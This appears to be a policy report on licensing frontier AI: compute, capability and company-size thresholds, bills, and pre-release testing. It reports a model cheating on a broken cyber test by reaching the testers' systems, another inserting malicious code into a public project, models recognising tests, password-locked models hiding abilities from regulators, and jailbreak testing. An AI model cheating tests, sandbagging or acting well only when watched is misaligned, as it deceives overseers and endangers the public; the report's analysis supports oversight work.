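If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual computation at run time, those four tenfold increases are worth 2.8 tenfold increases in training computation. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is above both thresholds, even though the model's weights would not have changed.

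Ord noted that many techniques stopped improving results after a certain point, and that the gains were largest on long tasks and on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. But developers were quickly raising that limit, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Hacking also benefits, since a computer can check whether an attack on a piece of software has worked.

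The expense of run-time computation gives some protection. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people could afford millions of such answers, but an attacker may need only one. Anyone who stole the weights would have to pay the same running costs, which is why Ord thought that heavy use of run-time computation would make both stolen and open weights less valuable.

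Adding run-time computation to the threshold would change what the law regulates, because the same weights could fall below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, depending on how much computation each used to run the model. Ord instead suggested a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that had received the extra training needed to exploit large amounts of run-time computation. Officials would then have to decide which models qualified, and the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made training compute attractive as a measure.

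Part of Ord's argument rested on reports that pre-training had stalled at about the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI now estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run on public record, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times its estimate for GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

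*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging position among researchers that training compute is still useful for a first screening but is not enough to base a whole regime on, and that governments also need ways to oversee models while they run.

### Narrow biology models

A model can be dangerous in one field without being large. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. By July 2024, outside researchers had estimated that one model met the lower threshold.

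Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold for specialised biological tools made sense. These tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers know less about how their abilities grow with compute. A threshold that works for language models may therefore work poorly for programs that predict protein structures.

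### When someone modifies a model

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For this model that would be less than 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a company would have to use more than thirty times as much compute before the rule made it a provider.

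The rule exempts small firms that adapt a model to answer customers' questions or summarise medical notes, but also someone who uses a little fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. Setting the fraction much lower would cover the whole industry of small adaptations and still miss the methods that remove refusals with the least compute, so a compute threshold is the wrong way to address that danger.

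### How many models cross each line

When the EU and the United States set their thresholds, each covered few models or none. Both now cover more because developers' spending has grown. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to this year's largest training run will be a fifth of the largest run next year and 1/125 of the largest run in three years.

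Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a separate projection for "notable" models, a narrower group chosen for qualities such as high performance, wide use or historical importance. It counted each new training run once, however many versions the developer later released.

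| Line | Date | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33 identified, 22 more uncertain | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30; 10 to 80 across scenarios | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235; 61 to 528 across scenarios | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's latest detailed published count is 33, but its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total is certainly higher now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months.

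Going from 30 models to 235 in three years would mean an average of nearly 70 new models a year above 10^26. An office that had to approve each one before anyone could use it would have to make more than one decision a week, while an office that only received notifications could file most of them and study a few.

### Moving the line

Heim and Koessler expected any compute threshold to need regular updating, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. But they also let smaller companies train such models, so a lower threshold would burden developers the law was meant to exempt. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless is a reason to raise it, as are better defences, if they enable society to withstand what those models can do.

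Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP but do not make the resulting model any more dangerous. The AI Act nevertheless lists hardware efficiency among the reasons for updating its threshold. A regulator that raises the threshold to keep its workload steady accepts more risk.

A law could instead set a threshold that adjusts automatically. Hooker proposed setting it at a percentile of the models released each year and combining it with an index of several measures of performance. A law could also cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that this would keep the number of covered models steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

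A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run keeps the number of covered models steady, but models it once covered can later fall below it. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26. After one more year of fivefold growth, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. A company could then repeat the run with better methods, get a more capable model and fall outside the law. A relative threshold keeps attention on unfamiliar abilities at the frontier, but it stops covering older dangers whether or not anyone has learned to contain them. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which many companies keep secret.

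The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act of parliament, but it has been slow to do so. In October 2025 its research centre published studies that covered the thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. Yet in April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Companies also have an interest in a stable threshold, since it could otherwise change while a training run is being planned or carried out.

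LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that the scope of a threshold should match the purpose of the policy. A government that only wants to know who is building large models can set a low threshold and accept that many of the models reported will be harmless. A licensing threshold should be higher, because each unnecessary application delays a lawful product. The government then needs another way to find dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

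## Thresholds set by ability or by company size

A licensing law could set its threshold by what a model can do or how large its developer is, instead of by training compute. Under a capability threshold, a legal duty applies once a model's measured ability, such as its skill at hacking, passes a set level. A company threshold applies to any developer whose revenue or AI spending is above a set amount, whichever model it builds. American officials and legislators wrote versions of both in the summer of 2026.

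A capability threshold is attractive because a model's danger comes from its abilities, and training compute is only a loose measure of those. A rule based on ability would cover any model that can break into a power company's network, however small, and exempt even huge models that lack that ability. It also would not need revision every time someone found a way to train equally capable models with less compute.

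### Two definitions based on ability

The White House used a capability threshold in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026. The order directed officials to create a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that determination after consulting other security and science officials. It does not depend on the developer's size or how much compute the developer used. Designation has only slight legal consequences. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the order states that it must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence.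 Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model that could help someone to culture a dangerous virus would not be designated unless it was also good at hacking.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chose a broader definition in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced on 21 July. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance at tasks" posing a serious risk to national security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety. It also covers several models working together as a system, even if none would qualify alone.

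A little fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards, a problem that compute thresholds handle badly. The words "could be modified" address this, but the definition doesn't limit how much modification to assume. With enough money and data, someone could probably make almost any good open-weight model dangerously capable in some area.

Warner's bill leaves the details to a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Officials from NIST, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two security agencies would choose some of the board's members, and the board would also include outside experts, some of them from AI companies. It would decide how to test for the relevant abilities and periodically reassess the tests. The board would have to meet within 120 days of the bill's enactment but could set its own timetable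 for the tests.

A developer of a covered model would have to register it and give the NSA its weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the developer would need no approval and would not have to fix anything the NSA found. The developer could release the model after the 21 days even if the NSA never opened the files, so this is a notification duty with a waiting period, not a licence. A developer that broke the rule would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's security guidance, so the fine would keep growing if the NSA gave none. The minimum fine would be $36.5 million a year, about half of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of computing power for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. Before any enforcement,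 the developer would get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over.

### Deciding which models to test

Nobody can measure a model's ability before the model exists, so a capability threshold cannot determine whether a training run needs permission or how well the developer must guard the weights from the first day. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, and the executive order lets them ask the government about models still under development. A duty could therefore take effect partway through a run. But some skills appear abruptly, so a reassuring result halfway through may not hold at the end.

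Under Warner's bill, the developer must work out before release whether its finished model is covered and so has to be tested. If a start-up wrongly concludes that its model falls short of the threshold, it will not give the NSA access, and NIST, which refers violations to the Attorney General, may discover the mistake only when the model is already on the market. If the start-up has published the weights, withdrawing them will achieve little. Developers also have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, since a careless search makes a model look exempt. King & Spalding suggest that companies be ready to document how they decided whether a model was covered.

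Testing every new model would solve this in principle, but there are too many to test. Hundreds already exceed the European Commission's lowest compute threshold.

A secret benchmark also prevents developers from knowing in advance whether a model is covered. Under the executive order they can ask, and officials share assessments "as appropriate", but a company planning a release a year ahead has no published score to work from. In August 2026 Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about this in a letter to the administration. The announcement from Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the standards for judging a model's national security risk "opaque".

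Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would reveal to attackers which techniques the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. A government could instead publish the kinds of task and the pass mark while keeping the actual problems secret, as examination boards do. Publishing these matters more for a licence than for a voluntary scheme, because a company that misjudges a secret threshold could unknowingly commit an offence under a licensing statute, whereas it breaks no law under the executive order.

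### Regulating the developer

The best-known case for company thresholds is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that the law should regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, and that spending on AI research and development would be a better trigger than a model's properties. In their view, training methods change too quickly for a compute threshold to stay useful, and many of the risks come from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models.

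The breach of Hugging Face supports the second point, because a duty on OpenAI to supervise its internal tests would have covered the unreleased prototype. Company thresholds are also practical, because an official can check them against a company's accounts before training starts, and a start-up can tell that it is exempt without testing its models.

However, a company's spending is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company can build or modify a dangerous model, and someone who steals one needs no research budget. AI spending is also harder to measure than it looks when a conglomerate uses the same engineers and data centres for AI and for other work.

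The leading American example is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The July text has three tiers:

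| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Duties increase with company size. For example, a large developer must publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor each year, and a very large one must also be assessed by a licensed private verifier. A company's figures include its affiliates, so it cannot avoid duties by splitting itself up. AI spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

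The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. A June draft used revenue alone. According to ArcaMax, it defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The draft's definitions largely followed those in state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version lowered the revenue figure and added spending, which brings in companies that spend heavily but sell little.

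The 36-month window also delays coverage of a fast-growing company. A developer that started from nothing and spent $50 million a month would take 20 months to reach $1 billion, long enough to train and release several models. Until then it would have only the duties of the lowest tier.

The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes the aim as reaching the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The official would have to consider advances in training methods, among other things. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official could not do.

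### Three hard cases

The table applies the three kinds of threshold to invented cases to show how they differ. It uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and, for company size, the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending figures without its compute requirement.

| Case | Compute | Ability | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up's cheap model, distilled from a frontier model | Missed | Covered, if someone tests it | Missed |
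| A university's small biology model | Missed | Missed by the executive order, possibly covered by Warner's bill | Missed |
| A rich company's mediocre model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

Suppose a start-up uses distillation to train the 20-billion-parameter model described earlier, buying the answers it trains on from a rival. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding the compute the rival used to generate the answers brings the total to about a ninth of the American threshold. If the model is very good at hacking, only a capability threshold can cover it.

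The FRONTIER Act would treat distillation more leniently than fine-tuning. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but does not list the compute used to generate training data. A company that downloaded and fine-tuned a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might count as a frontier developer, while one that trained a new model from scratch on that model's answers would not, even if the two resulting models were equally capable.

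If a leading laboratory distils its own model, a threshold based only on company size covers the result. The FRONTIER Act may not, because the safety plan it requires must apply to each of the developer's "frontier models", and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is not one. The bill therefore loses a main advantage of regulating the company, which is that small models come under the same duties as large ones.

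A university laboratory trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequence, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That would have slightly exceeded the 2023 executive order's threshold for biology models but fallen well short of its general one. The laboratory's AI budget is far below $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the model even if it were trained with more compute, because the bill covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

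The NSA's benchmark would also miss the model, because it measures hacking. Warner's definition includes risks to public health and does not require a model to be general, so it could cover the model if the board's tests included the relevant biology. Lawyers could still argue over whether a university that posts weights online for free has introduced them into "commerce", as the bill requires. The case supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that narrow systems need their own rules.

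**The mediocre model.** If a company with $20 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a chatbot that can do nothing dangerous, it would exceed both the compute threshold and the company thresholds. A capability threshold would exempt this chatbot, but not every mediocre model is harmless. A model that lags well behind its rivals can still break into a company's network, so the threshold has to be a fixed level of ability rather than a place in a ranking.

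If the same company had used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, however rich it was. A threshold based only on company size would still cover it, which might be sensible, since a company with that much money could train a far more capable model the following year.

Compute thresholds and company-size thresholds miss the same two models because both largely measure money. A law that combines them exempts more small firms but is no more likely to cover a cheap, dangerous model.

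### Selecting by size, deciding by ability

The usual compromise is to use compute or spending to decide which models must be tested, then use the test results to decide what happens next. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes the first of these steps. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems crossed a compute threshold would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market.

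The FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach. It identifies large developers by their compute, revenue and spending. Each must then set risk thresholds, assess whether its models have abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and review the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer chooses the thresholds, within minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, and decides whether to release or use the model, whereas a licensing law could hardly leave both decisions to the applicant.

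The sequence reduces the work of licensing. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. If one in ten proved to have a dangerous ability, three would need a full review and the other 27 would wait only for their tests. The sequence also lets requirements for security and advance notice depend on compute and spending, which are known before training, while rules on release and internal use depend on measured ability.

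However, it does not help with a model that the first step fails to select. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would roughly double the number of models to test by the end of 2028. The start-up's distilled model would still be far below that threshold unless the law counted the compute behind its training data. A better remedy is to let the regulator designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. The regulator would need some way to hear about such models, perhaps from security researchers or from the developer whose model was copied. If a model's weights are to be published, the regulator would have to designate it before release, when it may not know that the model exists.

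## Tests before release and whether they can support a decision

A law that licenses models based on their abilities needs test results that a regulator can act on. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the developer releases it or puts it to use. A rough result may be enough reason for a developer to strengthen its filters. A licensing decision needs better evidence, because the regulator may be keeping a lawful product off the market or allowing a possibly dangerous one onto it.

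### How testers examine a model

Testers start with a particular harm and work out how a model could contribute to it. "Cyberattack" is too broad to test, so they specify an attacker, a target and an outcome, such as "a person with little training uses the model to take over a company's network".

Testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm. For hacking, they usually use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. For biology, they cannot let anyone make a pathogen, so they rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory work, which make a good score harder to interpret. Tasks can also be faulty. AISI describes a cyber test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. A score gained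 by cheating does not measure the intended skill, and AISI acknowledges that its automated monitor may miss some attempts to cheat.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step they call elicitation, because a weak effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. They switch off its filters, give it the tools an attacker would have, let it run for a long time and repeat the task.

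To test the safeguards, testers switch the filters back on and try to get round them. The most valuable find is a "universal jailbreak", a general method that defeats a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find one had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but that every system they tested was still vulnerable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The protection this offers depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer that notices the failed attempts can reduce that chance, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk.

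Finally, testers compare the results with a limit set beforehand. Setting it early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date is likely to find its own results acceptable. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. This definition leaves room for argument, for example over how many systems count as "many".

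Tests of ability measure what a model can do, and tests of safeguards measure how hard it is for a user to misuse that ability. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do unprompted. Testers put the model in situations where it could deceive someone or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does. When Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project in July, it showed a dangerous propensity as well as skill. OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its developer intends, before staff may use it.

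### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI published a test of cyber ability that gave an unusually clear result. It had spent five months building the test range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted route in.

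The model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research section's administrator, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The testers gave it this objective and nothing else (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this range. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

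The result has limits, most of which AISI set out itself. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. The testers had turned off one Windows defence because it worked badly in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outward-facing computers. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a small, well-defended network when nobody responds to the attack. AISI also thought better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the result.

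Even this clear result did not settle whether to release the model. AISI said it supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as Critical, but OpenAI had already launched GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating two weeks earlier. OpenAI was relying on safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. A licensing law would have to specify how strong the safeguards on such a model must be, but tests of safeguards are much less conclusive.

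A model's failure at a task is also harder to interpret than its success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's later test, the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, and the router error helped the model, so the findings do not strictly conflict. But an official with only Irregular's result might have felt safer than the facts justified. If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. At a few hundred dollars an attempt, an attacker can afford fifty.

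### What the error rates would mean

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and the regulator's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In an average year, the regulator would hold up 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, and approve 0.4 dangerous ones. More than half of the models it held up would therefore be safe, and it would approve a dangerous model about once every two and a half years. Approval would still give the public some information, because only 2.4% of approved models would be dangerous, compared with 10% of those submitted.

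The regulator could add another test. The table assumes that the new test has the same error rates as the original and that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models held | Dangerous models approved | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Hold if either test flags the model | 1.92 | 0.08 | 3.42 |
| Hold only if both tests flag it | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

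Holding a model when either test flags it almost eliminates approvals of dangerous models but nearly doubles the number of safe models held. Holding a model only when both tests flag it reduces the number of safe models held but approves more dangerous ones. The right choice depends on how much harm a dangerous model or a delay would cause, which neither test measures.

A real regulator would not know its error rates. To estimate an 80% detection rate to within ten percentage points, it would need test results for about 60 models known to be dangerous. If two such models appeared each year, that would take 30 years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by deliberately training dangerous models and checking how many the test catches, but these models may be easier to catch than real ones.

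### When the model recognises the test

A second test adds little to the first if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well in both. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

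A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not believe it, or may believe it and still act as it would anywhere else, so the 96% is not the share of misleading results. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the model is safe. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers added that software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

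In the invented example, suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well during it. The detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the regulator approves 1.2 dangerous models a year instead of 0.4. About 7% of approved models are then dangerous, not far below the 10% before testing.

It is not yet known how far test awareness changes a model's behaviour in practice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, the company's analysis linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would want evidence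 of evaluation invariance, meaning that a model acts the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Testers could look for this by running one scenario many times with stronger and weaker hints that it is artificial.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a propensity test as important evidence, even when the model has written that the setting is a simulation. They replayed the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

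Awareness of being tested affects tests of ability differently. A model can hide its ability to carry out a break-in, but it cannot fake a successful one. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. A developer could use one to deceive a regulator. A high score on an ability test is therefore more trustworthy than a low one, which is a problem for a regime that would grant licences based on low scores.

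### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so some proposals would have the developer submit a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see what would follow if one of them were wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure, although the company wrote it under its own policy and not for a licence. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Several claims rest on others. For example, Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it "very unlikely"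 that its models have a severe, pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists the limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Anthropic says two of the four reasons make such a flaw only "somewhat unlikely", so the strength of the conclusion depends on how the reasons combine. Suppose each of four arguments has a 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that all four are wrong is less than 1% if they fail independently, but 30% if one mistake would undermine all of them. Failing to detect evaluation awareness could be such a mistake, since that awareness would distort the alignment tests and could also have distorted what the company learned from its earlier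 models.

A safety case suits a licensing system better than a veto system, because licensing requires the developer to persuade the regulator. It is also more useful to officials than a table of scores, which does not explain why the scores make the model safe to release. However, the applicant chooses the claims, and a reviewer may check each one carefully without noticing a danger the applicant left out.

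### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often point to drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That approval depends on agreed endpoints, controlled trials and a product that stays the same, and frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

An endpoint is the result that a trial sets out to measure, such as whether patients are alive after five years. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test in this way. It may also be impossible to list in advance all the harms that such a model could cause. The institute thinks that FDA-style approval best fits particular applications of AI, and that financial regulation may be a better guide for the underlying models. Its argument is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe in general. But a frontier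 licence could be limited to a few catastrophic harms. For some of those, testers can agree on an endpoint, such as whether the model obtained the administrator's password in Zero Energy.

Controlled trials compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, and regulators can compare the results with a century of data on other drugs. *Certified Safe* cites an even more exact standard from spaceflight, where American rules cap the expected number of casualties from a launch at 0.0001. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. The paper suggests that regulators could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, below an agreed ceiling, and could gather data in secure test environments. Testers have one advantage with AI, because they can run identical copies of a model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. But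 they cannot rerun society with and without the model. AISI's test, for instance, did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Drug regulators weigh benefits as well as risks. The AI Now Institute criticises AI policy for concentrating on harm and rarely asking for evidence that a system works. Zero Energy measured a dangerous skill, but companies can use the same skill to find security holes in their own networks. A regulator that relied on such tests alone would learn how approving a model might harm the public, but not what benefits the public would lose if it were refused.

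Opponents of licensing reject the comparison with drug approval. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that pre-market approval would lead to technological stagnation. AI Now Institute, which does not endorse a new agency, offers the best answer to those who think the science of testing AI is too immature. It points out that drugs were also poorly understood until the FDA made companies produce evidence, so requiring evidence can produce the knowledge regulators need. This precedent is encouraging, but drug companies could study one compound for years, while AI developers replace frontier models within months.

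### Standard tests and a 30-day review

The executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model, and Senator Warner's bill would require 21. Either period is plenty of time to run an existing test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, which would have required running several attempts at once. Thirty days would also allow many attempts to find a jailbreak.

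The testing period is too short to build a new range like Zero Energy, which took five months. It also leaves little time for the developer to fix what the testers find and for the testers to check the fixes. The FDA had a similar problem. In 1937, a medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress gave the agency 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and let the agency require trials of whether a drug works.

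A short review can therefore be no better than the tests already available. AISI has done some work to standardise them. In May 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practice, and in June it published parts of its research software, building on Inspect, its evaluation toolkit. Shared software helps two laboratories run the same test in the same way, but it does not give them a common pass mark or a common meaning for "hardened", which is why Irregular's finding and AISI's are hard to compare.

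Standard tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two of Irregular's categories, so those tests could not distinguish it from a stronger model. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". A regulator needs stable tests to treat applicants equally and new ones to assess the best models, so it would have to build the next range while using the current one.

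Testing can also stop. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. It could not resume most of its testing until the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A licence that depended on those tests would have delayed developers for weeks, and a veto with a 30-day deadline would have let their models through untested. In practice, AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed AISI (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

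### Models that change after approval

An approved drug keeps the same ingredients, but a developer that hosts an AI model can change its weights, filters and tools at any time, or let it compute for longer before answering. Each of these changes can make the model more dangerous than the version the testers saw.

*Certified Safe* warns of "model substitution", in which a company gets approval for one model and then runs another. A company might also drop some of its safety training because the model performs better without it. Officials could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if the file does. This would confirm that two files match, but not that the company's servers are running the approved one. It also would not cover the model's filters or tools. The paper calls the problem largely unsolved. It recommends protecting whistleblowers, and notes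 that developers have a reason to comply because they will soon need approval for their next model.

Requiring a regulator's approval for every change would be dangerous because it would delay urgent fixes. When a user discovers a jailbreak, the developer should fix it within hours. A workable rule would let developers make small changes immediately and repeat a set of automatic tests, much as OpenAI already retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A full evaluation would be necessary only when further training, new tools or more run-time computation could take the model past a capability threshold. The developer would usually judge whether a change could do that, so the regulator would need the power to check.

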